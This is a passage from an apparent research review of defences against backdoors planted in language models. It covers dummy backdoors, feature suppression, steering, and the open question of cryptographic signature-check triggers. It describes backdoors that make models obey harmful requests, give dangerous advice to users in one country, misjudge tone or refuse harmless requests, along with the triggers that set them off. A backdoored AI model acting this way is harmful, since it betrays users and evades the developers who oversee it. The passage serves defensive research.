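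But the researchers acknowledge that the similarity of the triggers may partly explain the result. The models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three rare words, which would not help against a trigger of another form. The researchers suggest that developers could deliberately plant backdoors and then remove them to protect against unknown ones, but they did not test the complete procedure on a model with a separate, unknown trigger.

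### Planting a dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure with more varied triggers. The attacker's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Its trigger was a long random string, a request written in the style of Shakespeare, or a particular sentence structure. The defender knew that the backdoor was meant to bypass refusals but didn't know the trigger.

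The defender first plants a second backdoor with the same aim as the attacker's and a known trigger, the word "BadMagic", using 200 examples. The defender then removes this backdoor by training the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The planted harmful behaviour is temporary and under the defender's control. If the two backdoors use the same mechanism, removing the planted one should also damage the attacker's.

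Before the defence, the attacker's triggers worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Afterwards they worked on 0% to 7%. The following table compares the defence with five others on the Llama model. Each figure is the percentage of 99 harmful requests, all containing the attacker's trigger, that the model did not refuse.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
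|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Further training on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Setting half of the fine-tuned weights to zero | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 83 | 88 | 69 |
| CROW, an earlier removal method | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The dummy method also trains the model to refuse, but further training on refusals alone left much of the backdoor in place, so the dummy trigger seems to contribute something. Measurements inside the models support the idea of a shared mechanism. Different triggers of the same type changed the activity in the middle and later layers in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1. For triggers of different types, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may be because the models were writing similar answers.

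Iwahana and colleagues reported no substantial loss of quality in the models' ordinary answers. The Llama model's score rose slightly. But when the defender received a finished Mistral model, its score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 on a ten-point scale, which a user might well notice.

The defender also has to guess the attacker's aim correctly, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that bypassed refusals. Planting a separate dummy for each plausible aim would take more computing power and might damage the model. The team did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

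### Suppressing shared features

A defender could also act directly on the mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to compare clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five features were each among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors.

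The team then tested these features on backdoors they had not used to find them. They changed the model's activity h while it was running:

h′ = h + α · dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and a negative α suppresses the feature. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of a text by 96%. It reduced the success of another, which gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country, by 79%. A different feature completely disabled a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the tone backdoor. No single feature worked for every backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test which one to suppress.

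The team therefore also tried blocking the five features during fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't use them to learn a backdoor. In the Qwen model, this reduced the success rate from 95% to 3% for a jailbreak backdoor and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. Blocking them worked less well on backdoors that caused refusals, and in a small Gemma model the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The method can protect a developer who trains a model on poisoned data, but not a customer who receives a model that already has a backdoor.

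### Steering without the trigger

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 finished models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have this word in their names. All of them differ from the originals, so an added backdoor would be hard to notice.

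The team steered the models along a direction based on six questions that Anthropic had used to detect when backdoored models were about to misbehave. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender doesn't normally have the trigger.

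This fits an earlier result of Mahmoud and colleagues. They built a similar direction from 50 questions, and pushing a model along it produced bad behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts. Pushing the other way was much less effective at stopping backdoors, reducing the success of the jailbreak backdoor by 44% but that of the refusal and tone backdoors by only 1% to 4%. A direction can therefore be good at causing or recognising misbehaviour even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it.

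Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Bouger and colleagues relied on such tests when they reported that unlearning had not harmed their models. Unlearning and steering are different interventions, but a test of written answers would make Bouger and colleagues' claim more convincing.

### Whether the results extend to cryptographic triggers

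A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because the model may still contain it in a form that the known trigger no longer activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods for making language models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Nobody has established whether this also happens when a model unlearns a trigger.

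The language-model studies mostly used backdoors that a model learns from examples, with triggers such as rare words, writing styles or the name of a country. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested one they inserted by editing the weights. It was harder to suppress, and the best of the five features reduced its success by only 42%. Even this backdoor was an ordinary association between a phrase and a response and used no cryptography.

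Disabling these backdoors therefore doesn't establish that a defence would also disable a signature check. Unlearning and dummy backdoors change mechanisms that several learned backdoors share, but an attacker who writes a check into the weights can keep it separate from those mechanisms. Ordinary gradient training may not change the check at all, as the persistence theorem of 2022 implies. The attacker would still need to connect the check to the model's output, and a defence might disrupt that connection if the connection ran through the features that control refusals. None of these studies tested a signature-check backdoor.
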